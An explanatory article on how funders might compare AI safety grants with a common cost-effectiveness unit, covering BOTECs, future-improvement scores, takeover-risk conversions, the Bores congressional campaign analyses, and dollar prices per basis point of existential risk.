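# A common unit of cost-effectiveness for comparing AI safety grants

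## What a common unit for grants has to do

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI systems from doing large-scale harm, whether through misuse or because people lose control of them. Foundations and wealthy donors fund much of this work through grants for activities as different as laboratory research, training for people who want to enter the field, and lobbying for new laws. A common unit of cost-effectiveness is a single measure of good done per dollar that a funder can apply to all of these grants, and perhaps also to grants in global health or biosecurity. Some global health funders already use such a measure. AI safety has no agreed measure, and some grantmakers doubt that it needs one.

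### Three applications for the same million dollars

Suppose a funder has $1 million and three applicants, each asking for the full amount. A team of four researchers wants to spend a year working on a method for detecting when an AI model deceives its users. A fellowship programme wants to train 30 people for careers in AI safety. The third applicant is campaigning for a law that would require AI developers to undergo outside safety audits, and its organisers believe the money would raise the chance of the law passing from 20% to 24%.

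A year later the funder could count the results. The research team might have produced two papers and some code, and the fellowship might have placed 12 people in AI safety jobs. The campaign might have gotten its law passed, though about three times in four it would not. Dividing the money by the counts gives $500,000 per paper and about $83,000 per person placed. Neither figure helps the funder choose, because the funder still doesn't know how many fellows a paper is worth. The campaign's result is the least informative, since the bill would probably fail whether the campaign was good or useless.

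The funder values papers, fellows and laws for what they lead to, so it has to compare them by how much each affects the same later outcome.

### The parts of a unit

The funder first needs a scale of value, and a scale needs two fixed points, as Celsius has the freezing and boiling points of water. One sets the zero and the other sets the size of a unit. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI safety, has worked out a scale for its global health grants. Zero is no change in anyone's life, and the foundation's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines the unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The foundation long called this unit the Open Phil dollar and recently renamed it to match the foundation's new name.

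The choice of zero often makes little difference, because a grant produces a change, and a one-point increase is the same size wherever the scale starts. But it does affect that increase as a percentage. If the funder lowers the zero so that the present stands at 200 instead of 100, a one-point increase is 0.5% instead of 1%. The ratio between two grants stays the same, but a percentage threshold set under the old zero has to be adjusted.

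The funder next needs conversion rates, which express the value of intermediate goals in units on the scale. Suppose the funder values a working deception detector at 40 units, one more person in the field at 2, and the audit law at 100. Suppose also that the research grant raises the chance of getting a detector by 5 percentage points, and that 7 of the 12 fellows would have found AI safety jobs without the programme.

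| Grant of $1M | What the money changes | Conversion rate | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | 5 points more chance of a detector | 40 per detector | 2 |
| Fellowship | 5 more people in the field | 2 per person | 10 |
| Campaign | 4 points more chance of the law | 100 for the law | 4 |

The fellowship scores higher than the campaign, but only at these conversion rates. If one more person in the field is worth half a unit, the fellowship's score falls to 2.5, below the campaign's. If the law is worth 300 units, the campaign scores 12 and beats the fellowship even at the original value per person. The result depends mostly on the conversion rates, for which the funder has the least direct evidence. But the funder can reuse these rates. Once it has decided what one more person in the field is worth, it can use that figure to assess every fellowship that applies.

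The cost of a grant is often easy to work out, but it gets harder when the grant pays for only part of a project. Hickman (2025), in *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing*, explains that when Coefficient Giving covers half the cost of a project, it usually credits itself with half the benefit. Without some such rule, two funders could each claim the whole of the same success, and both would look twice as effective as they were.

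The last part is the bar, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will make a grant. With a bar of 3 units per $1 million, the invented funder would turn down the research team and approve the fellowship and the campaign, if it had the money for both. Coefficient Giving sets its global health bar at around 2,000x, meaning each dollar should produce at least 2,000 Open Phil dollars of benefit, or roughly a year of healthy life for every $50. The bar rises when the foundation finds more strong opportunities than it can fund, and falls when more money arrives. A single bar also lets the foundation shift money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each, which is the main practical reason for wanting one scale across causes.

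### How a funder fills in the numbers

Such a scale usually measures health in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Evidence Action's *What are DALYs?* gives the formula as years of life lost plus years lived with disability. The years lived with disability are weighted by severity. For example, a year of blindness counts as 0.6 DALYs in Giving What We Can's *The DALY illusion part I comparing improvements*. With that weight, someone who goes blind, lives five more years and then dies ten years early accounts for 5 × 0.6 + 10 = 13 DALYs. Since a DALY is a loss, a health grant gets credit for the DALYs it averts.

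Most grants can fail, so the funder uses expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A near-certain return of 3,000x and a 10% chance of 30,000x have about the same expected value, and Coefficient Giving would accept either, even though the second grant will disappoint nine times in ten. A funder that reasons this way has to tolerate many failures and judge itself on the whole portfolio.

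A grant should be credited only with the difference it makes relative to the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025) includes a sample calculation for a small charity that spent $300,000 to raise about $800,000 for effective health charities. A survey of its donors suggested that 15% of the money came from people who had already learned about effective giving elsewhere. The staff subtracted that 15%, which lowered the return from $2.67 to $2.27 for each dollar spent. With research, somebody would probably have made the discovery eventually, so Hickman describes the benefit as a speed-up, the number of years by which the grant brings the result forward, with a default of five years.

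Put together, these make a back-of-the-envelope calculation, or BOTEC: a rough estimate that usually comes from multiplying a few guessed quantities. Hickman's simplified version is

cost-effectiveness = (benefits per year × years of benefits × chance of success) / cost.

Open Philanthropy applied the formula to a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis. It estimated that the drug, if it worked, would avert about 540,000 DALYs a year, worth 54 billion Open Phil dollars at 100,000 per DALY. The staff assumed that their funding would bring the treatment forward by one year and gave the research a 40% chance of success. The trial cost only $320,000, but they divided by $7 million, their rough estimate of the cost of everything that still had to happen before patients could benefit. The result was about 3,000x, above the bar.

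More than a year later, the staff thought 30% would have been a better guess for the chance of success, and three years for the speed-up. They also thought widespread adoption would take much longer than they had assumed. They still thought the grant was good, but an input that triples on a second look gives a fair idea of how rough a BOTEC is, even in a field with death rates and earlier trials to draw on.

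### Good per dollar, or dollars per good

A funder can express cost-effectiveness as units per dollar or dollars per unit. The two carry the same information for a single grant, but the average of one is generally not the reciprocal of the average of the other.

Suppose the invented funder finds a second $1 million and pays for both the research team and the fellowship. The two grants yield 2 and 10 units, so $2 million buys 12 units, or 6 per $1 million, which is the plain mean of 2 and 10. In dollars per unit, the grants cost $0.5 million and $0.1 million, and the plain mean is $0.3 million. That would be the average cost of a unit if the funder bought exactly one from each grantee, but it bought 12 units for $2 million, or about $0.167 million each.

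Giving What We Can's *The DALY illusion part II averaging* states the general rule that the plain mean of a set of ratios is right only when their denominators are equal. Donors who split a budget equally spend the same number of dollars on each option, so dollars should be the denominator. Someone who has only costs per unit can still get the right answer from the harmonic mean, here 2 / (1/0.5 + 1/0.1) = 0.167, but this is equivalent to converting the figures to units per dollar, averaging them and converting the result back.

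Uncertainty about a single grant can lead to the same mistake. The post *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives the example of a programme that costs $10,000 and has equal chances of saving 1, 100 or 199 lives. It saves 100 lives in expectation, which is $100 per life. Averaging the cost per life across the three cases instead gives nearly $3,400, because the worst case costs $10,000 per life. The error would be worse for AI safety grants, which have a wide range of plausible outcomes, often including no effect at all, because a grant with any chance of achieving nothing has no finite average cost per unit.

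Subtracting one charity's cost per DALY from another's is also misleading. In an example from Giving What We Can, one donor could move $1,000 from a charity that averts a DALY for $1,000 to one that does so for $50. A second donor could move the same sum from a charity that averts a DALY for $20 to one that does so for $10. The difference in cost per DALY is $950 for the first donor and only $10 for the second, but the first switch averts 19 more DALYs and the second averts 50 more.

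### How much money is at stake

AI safety grantmaking was small until recently. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (how to make AI systems act as people intend).

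The figures for other funders are less certain. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a directory whose figures are often best guesses from public information, puts 2026 funding at about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic. Its 2026 entries total roughly $1.8 billion, with some double counting. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because OpenAI has announced at least $1 billion over a year for life sciences, jobs and community programmes as well as for what it calls AI resilience. The directory has no entries for governments or for the AI companies' own safety teams. Public funding can be small by comparison. The UK's Alignment Project has about £27 million, part of it from OpenAI, for some 60 research projects, according to the Department for Science, Innovation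 & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Much more money may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes. That figure was a modelled projection, conditional on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic has since gone public, according to *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026). Chen, who founded the funding platform Manifund, also suspects that several of the field's main donors hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in AI valuations could shrink funding as quickly as it grew.

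The size of the budget matters for the unit because the funding bar depends on it. A bar that suited Coefficient Giving's AI safety spending in 2024 may not suit a budget six times as large. The foundation also says staff time is its main constraint, and it approved one recent $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A unit that takes a month of modelling to apply would be of little use at that pace.

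### The proposals

Proposals for the scale differ widely. One measures the percentage increase in the expected value of the whole future, where zero is the value if the Sun destroyed everything now. Another measures reductions in existential risk, the probability of an event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, in units of a hundredth of a percentage point or one in a million. A third takes the scale that global health funders use for health and income and extends it to catastrophes. Some researchers would measure the work itself, in research-years weighted for quality and relevance, or compare grants directly with each other without an outside scale. Other grantmakers decide mainly by judgement and treat estimates as one factor. These choices reflect disagreements about whether anyone can estimate the inputs well enough, whether one scale can cover values as different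 as present health and the long-run future, and how much less the next dollar achieves than the average one.

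## The value of the whole future as the unit

The widest of these scales covers everything that might ever happen. Zach Stein-Perlman, who researches priorities for donors concerned with the long-run future, proposed it in 2026 because he had no unit for comparing very different kinds of donation. He sets the expected value of the multiverse, meaning everything that exists, at 100, and sets zero at what that expected value would be if the Sun went supernova now. One unit, a 1% future-improvement, is an increase from 100 to 101.

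The scale measures only what depends on Earth, because anything good that other civilisations would do regardless appears at both ends and cancels out. Values can exceed 100, since 100 is the average over all the good and bad futures that now seem possible. Stein-Perlman guesses that if everyone magically became perfectly wise, kind and well coordinated, the gain would be 900%, though he calls the figure unstable. On that guess, the future we can now expect is worth a tenth of the one we could expect if that happened.

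Stein-Perlman's unit of cost-effectiveness is a 1% future-improvement per $5 billion, which he writes as 1x. A 1x grant of $1 million therefore buys 0.0002% of future-improvement, and a 50x grant buys 1% per $100 million. He chose $5 billion for convenience, because it put many decent opportunities between 1x and 20x, and he likes numbers of about that size. One reader suggested writing the same unit as 20 basis points per $1 billion (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and Stein-Perlman had no objection. These would be basis points of the future's expected value, so comparing them with basis points of catastrophe risk requires a conversion.

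### Why measure the whole future

The argument for such a broad unit starts from the importance of choosing between kinds of grant. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, the first post in Stein-Perlman's series on grantmaking, argues that this choice matters more than choosing within one kind. He thinks the next dollar in a great category does far more than ten times as much good as the next dollar in a mediocre one.

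He gives an example with a bar of 1x. A grantmaker who finds a new 10x project and moves $1 million to it from a 1x project gains the equivalent of $9 million spent at the bar. A grantmaker who rescues a $1 million application worth 1.5x gains only $500,000, an eighteenth as much. If gaps of that size are common, a funder who ranks research teams perfectly but never compares research with politics gets only the less important decision right. Comparing the two requires a unit that applies to both.

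A narrower unit, such as a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of AI takeover (AI systems gaining lasting control of the world against human wishes), would cover much of the field. Stein-Perlman also considers this unit reasonable, since a funder can work out conversion rates for everything else. But some grants aim to improve what happens if there is no takeover, for example by helping wiser people into the positions where the big decisions about advanced AI will be made.

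Eric Neyman, who writes about political giving, puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 75%, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20%. He thinks nearly all the value lies in the futures that go extremely well, which have a combined probability of 15%. Raising the 75% to 76% increases that to 15.2%, a future-improvement of 1.3%. Raising the 20% to 21% increases it to 15.75%, a future-improvement of 5%. A funder who counted only takeover risk would miss the second gain, though on Neyman's numbers it is nearly four times as large as the first.

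### What a point of takeover risk is worth

To turn takeover risk into future-improvement, Stein-Perlman assumes that a future under AI takeover is worth nothing, the same as the supernova, though he isn't sure whether it would be better or worse. Let *p* be the probability of takeover and *V* the value of a future without it. The expected value of the future is then (1 − *p*)*V*. Cutting *p* by one percentage point adds 0.01*V*, and dividing the gain by the starting value gives

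future-improvement from one point less takeover risk = 1% / (1 − *p*).

The *V* cancels, so nobody has to say how good a future without takeover would be. The *p* stays.

| Probability of takeover | Value of cutting it by one point | Value of cutting it to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11% | 11% |
| 40% | 1.67% | 67% |
| 90% | 10% | 900% |

If the risk of existential catastrophe is 90%, the future has only a 10% chance of being worth anything, so reducing the risk by one percentage point raises the future's expected value by a tenth. The same reduction raises it by about a ninetieth if the risk is 10%.

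Two funders who agree on what a project does can still score it differently if they disagree about the probability of takeover, *p*. Suppose they both believe that a $5 billion programme would cut takeover risk by one percentage point. The funder who thinks takeover has a 10% chance scores it at 1.11x, and the funder who thinks it has a 90% chance scores it at 10x. This disagreement doesn't affect the ranking of projects that work only by reducing takeover risk, because each funder multiplies all of them by the same factor. It can reverse the ranking when one of the projects works in another way. For example, a rival $5 billion programme that would make futures without takeover 2% better scores 2x at any value of *p*. The first funder prefers the rival, the second prefers to cut the risk, and the two programmes tie when *p* is 50%.

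The funders would still disagree if the unit were percentage points of takeover risk. The takeover programme would then score the same for both, but the rival's score would depend on *p* instead.

The same formula works for other catastrophes. If the chance of an existential catastrophe from biology is 2%, removing one percentage point of it is worth 1%/0.98, or 1.02%. That is less than the 1.67% for a percentage point of takeover risk at 40%, because an AI takeover may still happen in a world that avoids the biological catastrophe.

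### An election, a super PAC and a year of nonprofit work

Stein-Perlman illustrates the unit with several back-of-the-envelope calculations. One concerns Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026 with AI safety as a main priority. Another concerns an imagined super PAC (a political committee that can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a campaign) for AI safety. A third covers the whole AI safety nonprofit sector. When a calculation needs a probability of takeover, he uses 40%.

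| | Bores campaign | AI safety super PAC | AI safety nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1M more | $50M, starting from nothing | $10M more, on top of $1B a year |
| Outcome with a known value | Bores wins | US government is great on AI safety forever | One year of the whole sector's work |
| Value of that outcome | 0.25% | 30 points less takeover risk × 1.67% = 50% | 0.8 points × 1.67% + 0.6% = about 2% |
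| Share of it the money buys | 6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Future-improvement bought | 0.015% | 0.05% | 0.002% |
| Per $1M | 0.015% | 0.001% | 0.0002% |
| Score | 75x on the margin | 5x on average | 1x on the margin |

The last step in each column divides by 0.0002%, which is what $1 million buys at 1x.

In the nonprofit column, a year of the sector's work reduces the chance of takeover by 0.8 points and makes the future 0.6% better if there is no takeover. The unit lets him add these two effects. He then assumes that 1% more money would raise the sector's value by only 0.1%, because the best projects already have funding. Without that assumption, the score would be an average of 2% for $1 billion, or 10x. The super PAC's 5x is also an average, so it should be compared with the nonprofits' 10x, which is higher.

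The 75x may not be Stein-Perlman's real estimate. He warns that some of these numbers are his real beliefs and others are arbitrary placeholders, and he doesn't say which are which. Nearly all of them follow the word "suppose" or "if". He offers the calculations to demonstrate the method, and says his real ones look the same but have thought behind each number.

The inputs also depend on each other. A reader who puts takeover at 10% can't just replace 1.67% with 1.11% in the super PAC column, because there are no longer 30 points of risk for a great government to remove. The value of a Bores victory has the same problem, but it is harder to see because he states the value directly as 0.25%, which already includes his beliefs about takeover.

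Some funders also can't act on a high score. Federal law capped gifts to Bores at $7,000 a person, half for the primary and half for the general election, and only US citizens and permanent residents could give. Raising $1 million would have taken at least 143 donors, each named on the public record. Stein-Perlman says that a dollar from large donors to nonprofits is worth much less than a dollar of political money from small donors, and he sets a different bar for each. A 5x opportunity might be excellent for a foundation but too weak for someone who can make only limited political donations.

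### Neyman's case for the same campaign

Anyone can check the reasoning for a donation to Bores, because Neyman published his analysis on the day the campaign began. Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) called donating one of the best chances he had seen to reduce existential risk from AI. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York bill that has since been signed into law. As Neyman described it, the bill would make the largest AI developers follow a safety plan and report serious incidents.

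The district is safely Democratic, so the Democratic primary would decide the seat. Neyman gave Bores a 20% chance of winning it. An extra donation changes the result only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly, so Neyman estimated the chance of that. His simplest model treats every winning margin from 0 to 30 percentage points as equally likely, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a margin under one point. He multiplied this by two-thirds, the chance that Bores is one of the top two candidates, and by one-half, the chance that he is the loser of the two, to get 1 in 90. A somewhat more careful model gave 1.45%. With about 90,000 voters, 1,000 votes is slightly more than one point, so he settled on a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes.

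He then guessed that $300 of advertising would gain Bores one vote. That is three times his usual figure for a primary, because the district is rich and New York advertising is expensive. At that price, $300,000 gains 1,000 votes and raises Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, so one percentage point costs about $190,000.

Early money buys advertisements, and raising a lot at the start also makes a candidate look strong and attracts endorsements. Neyman counted a dollar given in 2025 as worth two given in 2026, and a dollar given on the first day as worth two and a half. He then took off about 10% because a well-funded Bores might provoke the technology industry's super PAC to spend more against him. His final estimates were $85,000 per percentage point on launch day, with a 50% interval of $40,000 to $170,000, and $105,000 for the rest of 2025.

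For the value of a victory, Neyman multiplied four more guesses:

- Existential risk is 5 percentage points lower if the US government generally makes wise decisions on AI than if it makes unwise ones.
- Congress accounts for about 10% of what the government does, weighted by importance.
- Having Bores there would make Congress 2% better on AI.
- He would do as much good again by other routes, such as becoming a cabinet secretary, which doubles the total.

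The product is 0.02 percentage points, or 1 in 5,000.

Stein-Perlman's unit allows the two analyses to be compared. If all of Neyman's reduction in existential risk counts as a reduction in takeover, then at a 40% chance of takeover a Bores victory is worth 0.02 × 1.67%, or about 0.033% future-improvement. Stein-Perlman's illustration uses 0.25%, seven and a half times as much. Stein-Perlman is more cautious about the effect of money. His 6 points for $1 million is $167,000 a point, between Neyman's price for late 2025 and the roughly $210,000 that Neyman's method implies for 2026. Overall, Neyman's published figures come to about 20x on launch day and 16x later in 2025, compared with Stein-Perlman's 75x.

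Some of the gap is probably because the numbers measure different things. Neyman's 1 in 5,000 covers existential risk alone, while future-improvement includes making a surviving world better. In December 2025 Neyman judged gifts to Bores about 25 times as good as gifts to standard AI safety nonprofits, but about 10 times as good for a donor who cares only about preventing takeover. That would explain a factor of two and a half. The rest may be a real disagreement or may just reflect a placeholder. Without a common unit, it would be hard to see that the two men roughly agreed on how money affects an election but disagreed widely on how much the election is worth.

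Besides the long multiplication, Neyman offered a comparison that readers can consider without any view on the probability of extinction. At his launch-day rate, 100 percentage points of winning chance would cost $8.5 million, though he meant the rate to apply only to the next dollar and wasn't claiming that this sum would guarantee victory. He guessed that the same money could create about ten new careers in AI governance, which he thought would probably be a good deal less valuable than having Bores in Congress.

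*Epistemic spot check*, an independent review of the election half of Neyman's model, rebuilt it with ranges in place of single numbers. The reviewer found the structure very reasonable, but the 50% interval for the price of a percentage point widened to between $36,000 and $380,000. Most of that uncertainty came from the cost of a vote, for which the reviewer's 50% interval spanned a factor of ten after a short literature search. The reviewer also described the multiplier for early money and the discount for provoking opponents as made up. The review did not estimate how much a seat in Congress would lower the risk of extinction, which the reviewer thought much harder to do.

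### What the primary result can show

Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator backed by the retiring congressman. Lasher led 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The Cornell Daily Sun's *Voters Go to the Polls Across New York to Decide Key Races* (2026) put the margin at 4.1% and reported that political committees with an interest in AI had spent $26 million on the race. City & State (2026) called it New York's most expensive congressional primary of the year and listed OpenAI among the winners.

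Bores's loss is weak evidence about whether donors made a mistake, because Neyman had told them that a loss was 80% likely. About a month after the launch, Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10.5%, roughly half of Neyman's 20%. The market therefore put the chance of a loss at 89.5%, and someone who began with equal trust in both forecasts should now favour the market by about 53 to 47.

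The calculation depends most on how much another dollar would have changed the chance of winning, which an election result doesn't reveal. If turnout was near the 90,000 that Neyman assumed, Lasher won by about 3,700 votes. At $300 a vote, $1.1 million more would have closed the gap. But the $300 figure is itself in doubt, and by the end an extra vote may well have cost more. Neyman had been thinking of a campaign deciding how to spend its three-millionth dollar. Two months before the vote, Neyman (2026) reported in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* that one hostile super PAC, Leading the Future, had already spent about $2.5 million on attack advertisements. By then he also thought a close race had become more likely, which would make each extra vote worth more.

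Testing the price of a vote properly would require many similar primaries in which spending varied for reasons unrelated to the candidates' chances. Even that kind of test couldn't check the 0.25%, because if Bores had won, people could have observed what he did in Congress but not the future in which he lost.

### Letting the numbers decide

Stein-Perlman calls his approach "BOTEC maximalism". He quantifies everything he can and relies heavily on those numbers to make decisions. As far as he knows, nobody outside his team works this way.

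He also thinks most people are right not to rely on such calculations. In his experience, even mathematically minded people often produce calculations much worse than their intuition, because the errors in their inputs are larger than the real differences between the options. He believes his team can do better because its members are good at valuing many different goals and the team is small enough to share what it knows and argue out disagreements. He expects the method to work less well in a large organisation. He says the skill takes a feel for numbers, a lot of knowledge of the subject, and a long period of putting numbers on everything and resolving the contradictions that turn up. He doesn't try to prove that he has this skill, and tells readers they need not trust him.

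He suggests a simpler method for anyone without that practice: keeping a list of things that seem about equally good, noting how they compare with the bar, and judging each new proposal against the list.

Much of Stein-Perlman's method relies on conversion rates he has already settled on for intermediate goals, such as better US government policy on AI safety or more technical research. He says converting these goals into future-improvement is the most confusing part of many of his calculations, and that he can't publish the rates he uses.

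In a comment elsewhere, Stein-Perlman valued a year of the AI safety nonprofit sector at about 50 billion times a marginal dollar. He inferred that a researcher who accounts for one five-thousandth of the sector is worth about $10 million a year, though he added that this depends on the person. His illustration for the nonprofit sector implies a ratio of 10 billion instead. If a year of the sector is still worth 2%, using the higher ratio lowers the score of the next dollar from 1x to 0.2x. The illustration was not meant to be exact, but the difference shows how much a single unpublished judgement can change a published score.

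### Where the numbers are weakest

Mo Putera, whose suggestions Stein-Perlman acknowledged, accepts that choosing between kinds of grant matters more than choosing within them. But he finds calculations like these much less persuasive for comparing different kinds of grant than for comparing grants of the same kind.

Suppose a funder is comparing two candidates for Congress who would be equally useful once elected. Both scores are multiplied by the value of a victory, so if that value is wrong by a factor of ten, both scores are wrong by a factor of ten and the ranking doesn't change. If the funder is instead comparing a candidate with a research group, that value affects only the candidate's score, and an error in it can change the ranking.

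Stein-Perlman makes the same point about cancellation and advises people to use the narrower comparison when they can. Neyman does this for readers who worked on AI safety and worried that a public gift to a Democrat might later keep them out of a government job. He measured both the benefit of the gift and the risk to their careers in "milliBoreses", where one milliBores is a 0.1% increase in the chance that Bores is elected. Giving $7,000 to Bores, and to the few equally good candidates likely to run later, was worth about 2 milliBoreses.

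To estimate the downside, Neyman guessed that a record of such gifts had a 10% chance of keeping a technical researcher out of a government job they would otherwise have got. If a researcher has a 10% chance of wanting such a job, and would do 3% as much good in it as Bores would in Congress, the expected loss is 10% × 10% × 3% of a Bores victory, or 0.3 milliBoreses, so the researcher should donate. Neyman thought the decision was much closer for people in AI policy, who are more likely to want such jobs and to be turned down over a donation. The comparison didn't require knowing what electing Bores would do for the future, because the benefit and the loss were both measured in Bores victories.

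Putera cites the climate team at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, as a larger example of the same approach. The team compares climate projects quantitatively through the uncertainties they share, without necessarily converting everything into one unit. This works because all the projects are in climate. A funder choosing between a congressional campaign and a laboratory has much less shared uncertainty to cancel out, and their choice would still imply a conversion even if they didn't state one.

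Rough conversion rates may still be enough when the gap between scores is very wide. In Stein-Perlman's illustration, the campaign would still match the nonprofits' score if a Bores victory were worth only a seventy-fifth of the assumed 0.25%. The campaign would still score 10x with Neyman's much lower value for a victory and Stein-Perlman's more cautious view of what money buys. A gap of two or three times would be far less secure, since these two well-informed people differ by more than that on the value of one seat.

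But the width of the gap depends on the conversion rates, and outsiders can't inspect the ones Stein-Perlman uses. Putera says he has to take them on trust and would like other grantmakers to publish theirs. He has some reason to be wary, since six researchers who valued pieces of research against each other in an experiment had inconsistent preferences and disagreed widely. A funder can already adopt the scale, the formula for takeover risk and the 1x from Stein-Perlman's posts, but it would have to supply its own values for a law, a seat in Congress or a year of research.

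## The probability of catastrophe as the unit

On Stein-Perlman's scale, a funder has to judge how good the future would be as well as how likely people are to reach it. A narrower measure counts only reductions in existential risk, usually in basis points or microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, and a hundred microdooms make a basis point.

The main argument for this unit is that people can share it even if they disagree about the size of the future. Suppose one funder expects 10^20 future people and another expects 10^40. They will disagree about how many lives a grant saves. But a grant that averts six microdooms is worth twice as much as one that averts three, whatever the future is worth, so both funders rank the two grants the same way. The unit also doesn't need the 1/(1 − *p*) factor that converts takeover risk into future-improvement. Someone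 who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% can both record that a project averts five basis points.

A funder can also use a price per basis point to rule out whole causes quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated this century's existential risk at about one in a million from asteroids and one in a thousand from climate change. At $100 million per basis point, removing all the asteroid risk would be worth $1 million, and removing all the climate risk would be worth $1 billion. If every realistic asteroid project costs far more than $1 million, a funder who cares only about existential risk can rule out asteroids.

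### The prices of 2021

Linch Zhang had that use in mind in November 2021, when he asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how much money they would trade for one basis point. The forum is a website for people who want to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Zhang was comfortable paying about $100 million if the estimate of the risk reduction was resilient. He leaned towards accepting $300 million for urgent grants. He was weakly against funding work at $1 billion per basis point, though he thought research and seed funding for it could make sense.

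He based these numbers on a project that people had recently changed their minds about and now wanted to fund. He then raised the price twice, once because he might be too optimistic about the project and once because he expected more money to arrive. He couldn't name the project, so nobody else could check the starting point.

Another respondent gave a gut estimate of about $1 billion, but thought that existing grants did much better than that and saw little hope of scaling them up. Stein-Perlman began at $50 million for well-directed money, then asked himself whether he would take $100 million away from existing organisations in return for one basis point. He decided he would not, so he lowered his figure to $25 million for well-directed money and $50 million for typical spending.

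Simon Skade assumed the movement had $50 billion and guessed how much the risk of catastrophe would rise if it lost some or all of that money. He thought losing $2 billion would raise the risk from 10% to 10.13%, an increase of 13 basis points, or $154 million per basis point. He thought losing all $50 billion would raise it to 17%, an average of $71 million per basis point.

An earlier figure was much higher. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, told Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, that one of the foundation's calculations came to about $200 trillion per world saved. That is $20 billion per basis point, or ten-thousandth. The calculation covered a single biosecurity programme of research to speed up the response to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could usefully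 spend far more on the long-run future, so it chose something robust that could absorb a lot of money and estimated the benefits conservatively. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. Her figure was a lower bound on how much good the money could do, so a basis point should cost at most $20 billion.

| Who gave the price | Per basis point | Per microdoom | Future-improvement score |
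|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman | $25M to $50M | $0.25M to $0.5M | 3.3x to 1.7x |
| Zhang, comfortable | $100M | $1M | 0.83x |
| Zhang, if urgent | $300M | $3M | 0.28x |
| Zhang, weakly against | $1B | $10M | 0.083x |
| Cotra, floor for one biosecurity programme | $20B | $200M | 0.0026x |

The scores in the last column are based on a 40% chance of AI takeover for every row except Cotra's, which uses a 2% chance of biological catastrophe. At 40%, a basis point is worth 0.0167% of future-improvement. A 1x grant of $100 million buys 0.02%, so Zhang's comfortable price scores slightly below 1x.

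In September 2022 Zhang added a warning that his figures were off-the-cuff and not robust. He worried that others would base large decisions on them and then cite one another. By then he saw more reasons for a higher price than for a lower one, though he also thought overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending.

SoGive, which researches charities for donors, quoted the warning but still used the forum answers to suggest a range of $100 million to $5.17 billion, adding that the estimates weren't robust enough for the most important decisions. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) mentions a set of private estimates that works backwards from Zhang's price and is meant to cover everything in effective altruism. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* uses the median of a collection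 of funding bars, about $460 million per basis point. Agreement between such figures is weak evidence when several of them go back to one thread of guesses.

### What a reduction is worth and what it costs

The thread's answers ranged from $25 million to $100 trillion, largely because people were answering different questions. Some worked out what a basis point is worth. One reader multiplied seven billion people by the $5,000 or so that it costs to save a life, and got $3.5 billion. Sempere's answer at the time included future people:

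value of a basis point = 0.0001 × *N* × *X* / *d*

Here *N* is the population, *X* is the dollar value of a year of one person's life, and *d* is the yearly discount rate. With ten billion people, $10,000 a year and a 3% discount rate, a basis point is worth $333 billion. With a 0.01% discount rate, it is worth $100 trillion. The discount rate partly reflects how much someone cares about future generations, so pricing a basis point this way brings back the disagreement the unit was supposed to avoid.

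None of this determines what a funder should pay. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, and he would have paid that if necessary. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would be a mistake. He suspects that the same confusion between what something is worth and what to pay for it has inflated the valuations of projects that aim to protect the long-run future.

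Suppose a funder has $900 million and values a basis point at $20 billion. It can buy ten basis points at $30 million each, ten more at $60 million each, and another ten at $100 million each. The first twenty use up its budget, so its bar is $60 million per basis point. If it had instead spent the $900 million on a single basis point, it would have gained something it values at $20 billion, but given up the twenty basis points it could have bought with the same money.

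Zhang was puzzled that Cotra's price of $20 billion per basis point was so far from his own. He reasoned that a funder who values the world at $200 trillion should keep spending until a basis point costs $20 billion. That is right if the funder has enough money to reach that point, but another reader replied that the whole movement had perhaps $50 billion, which would buy two and a half basis points at that price.

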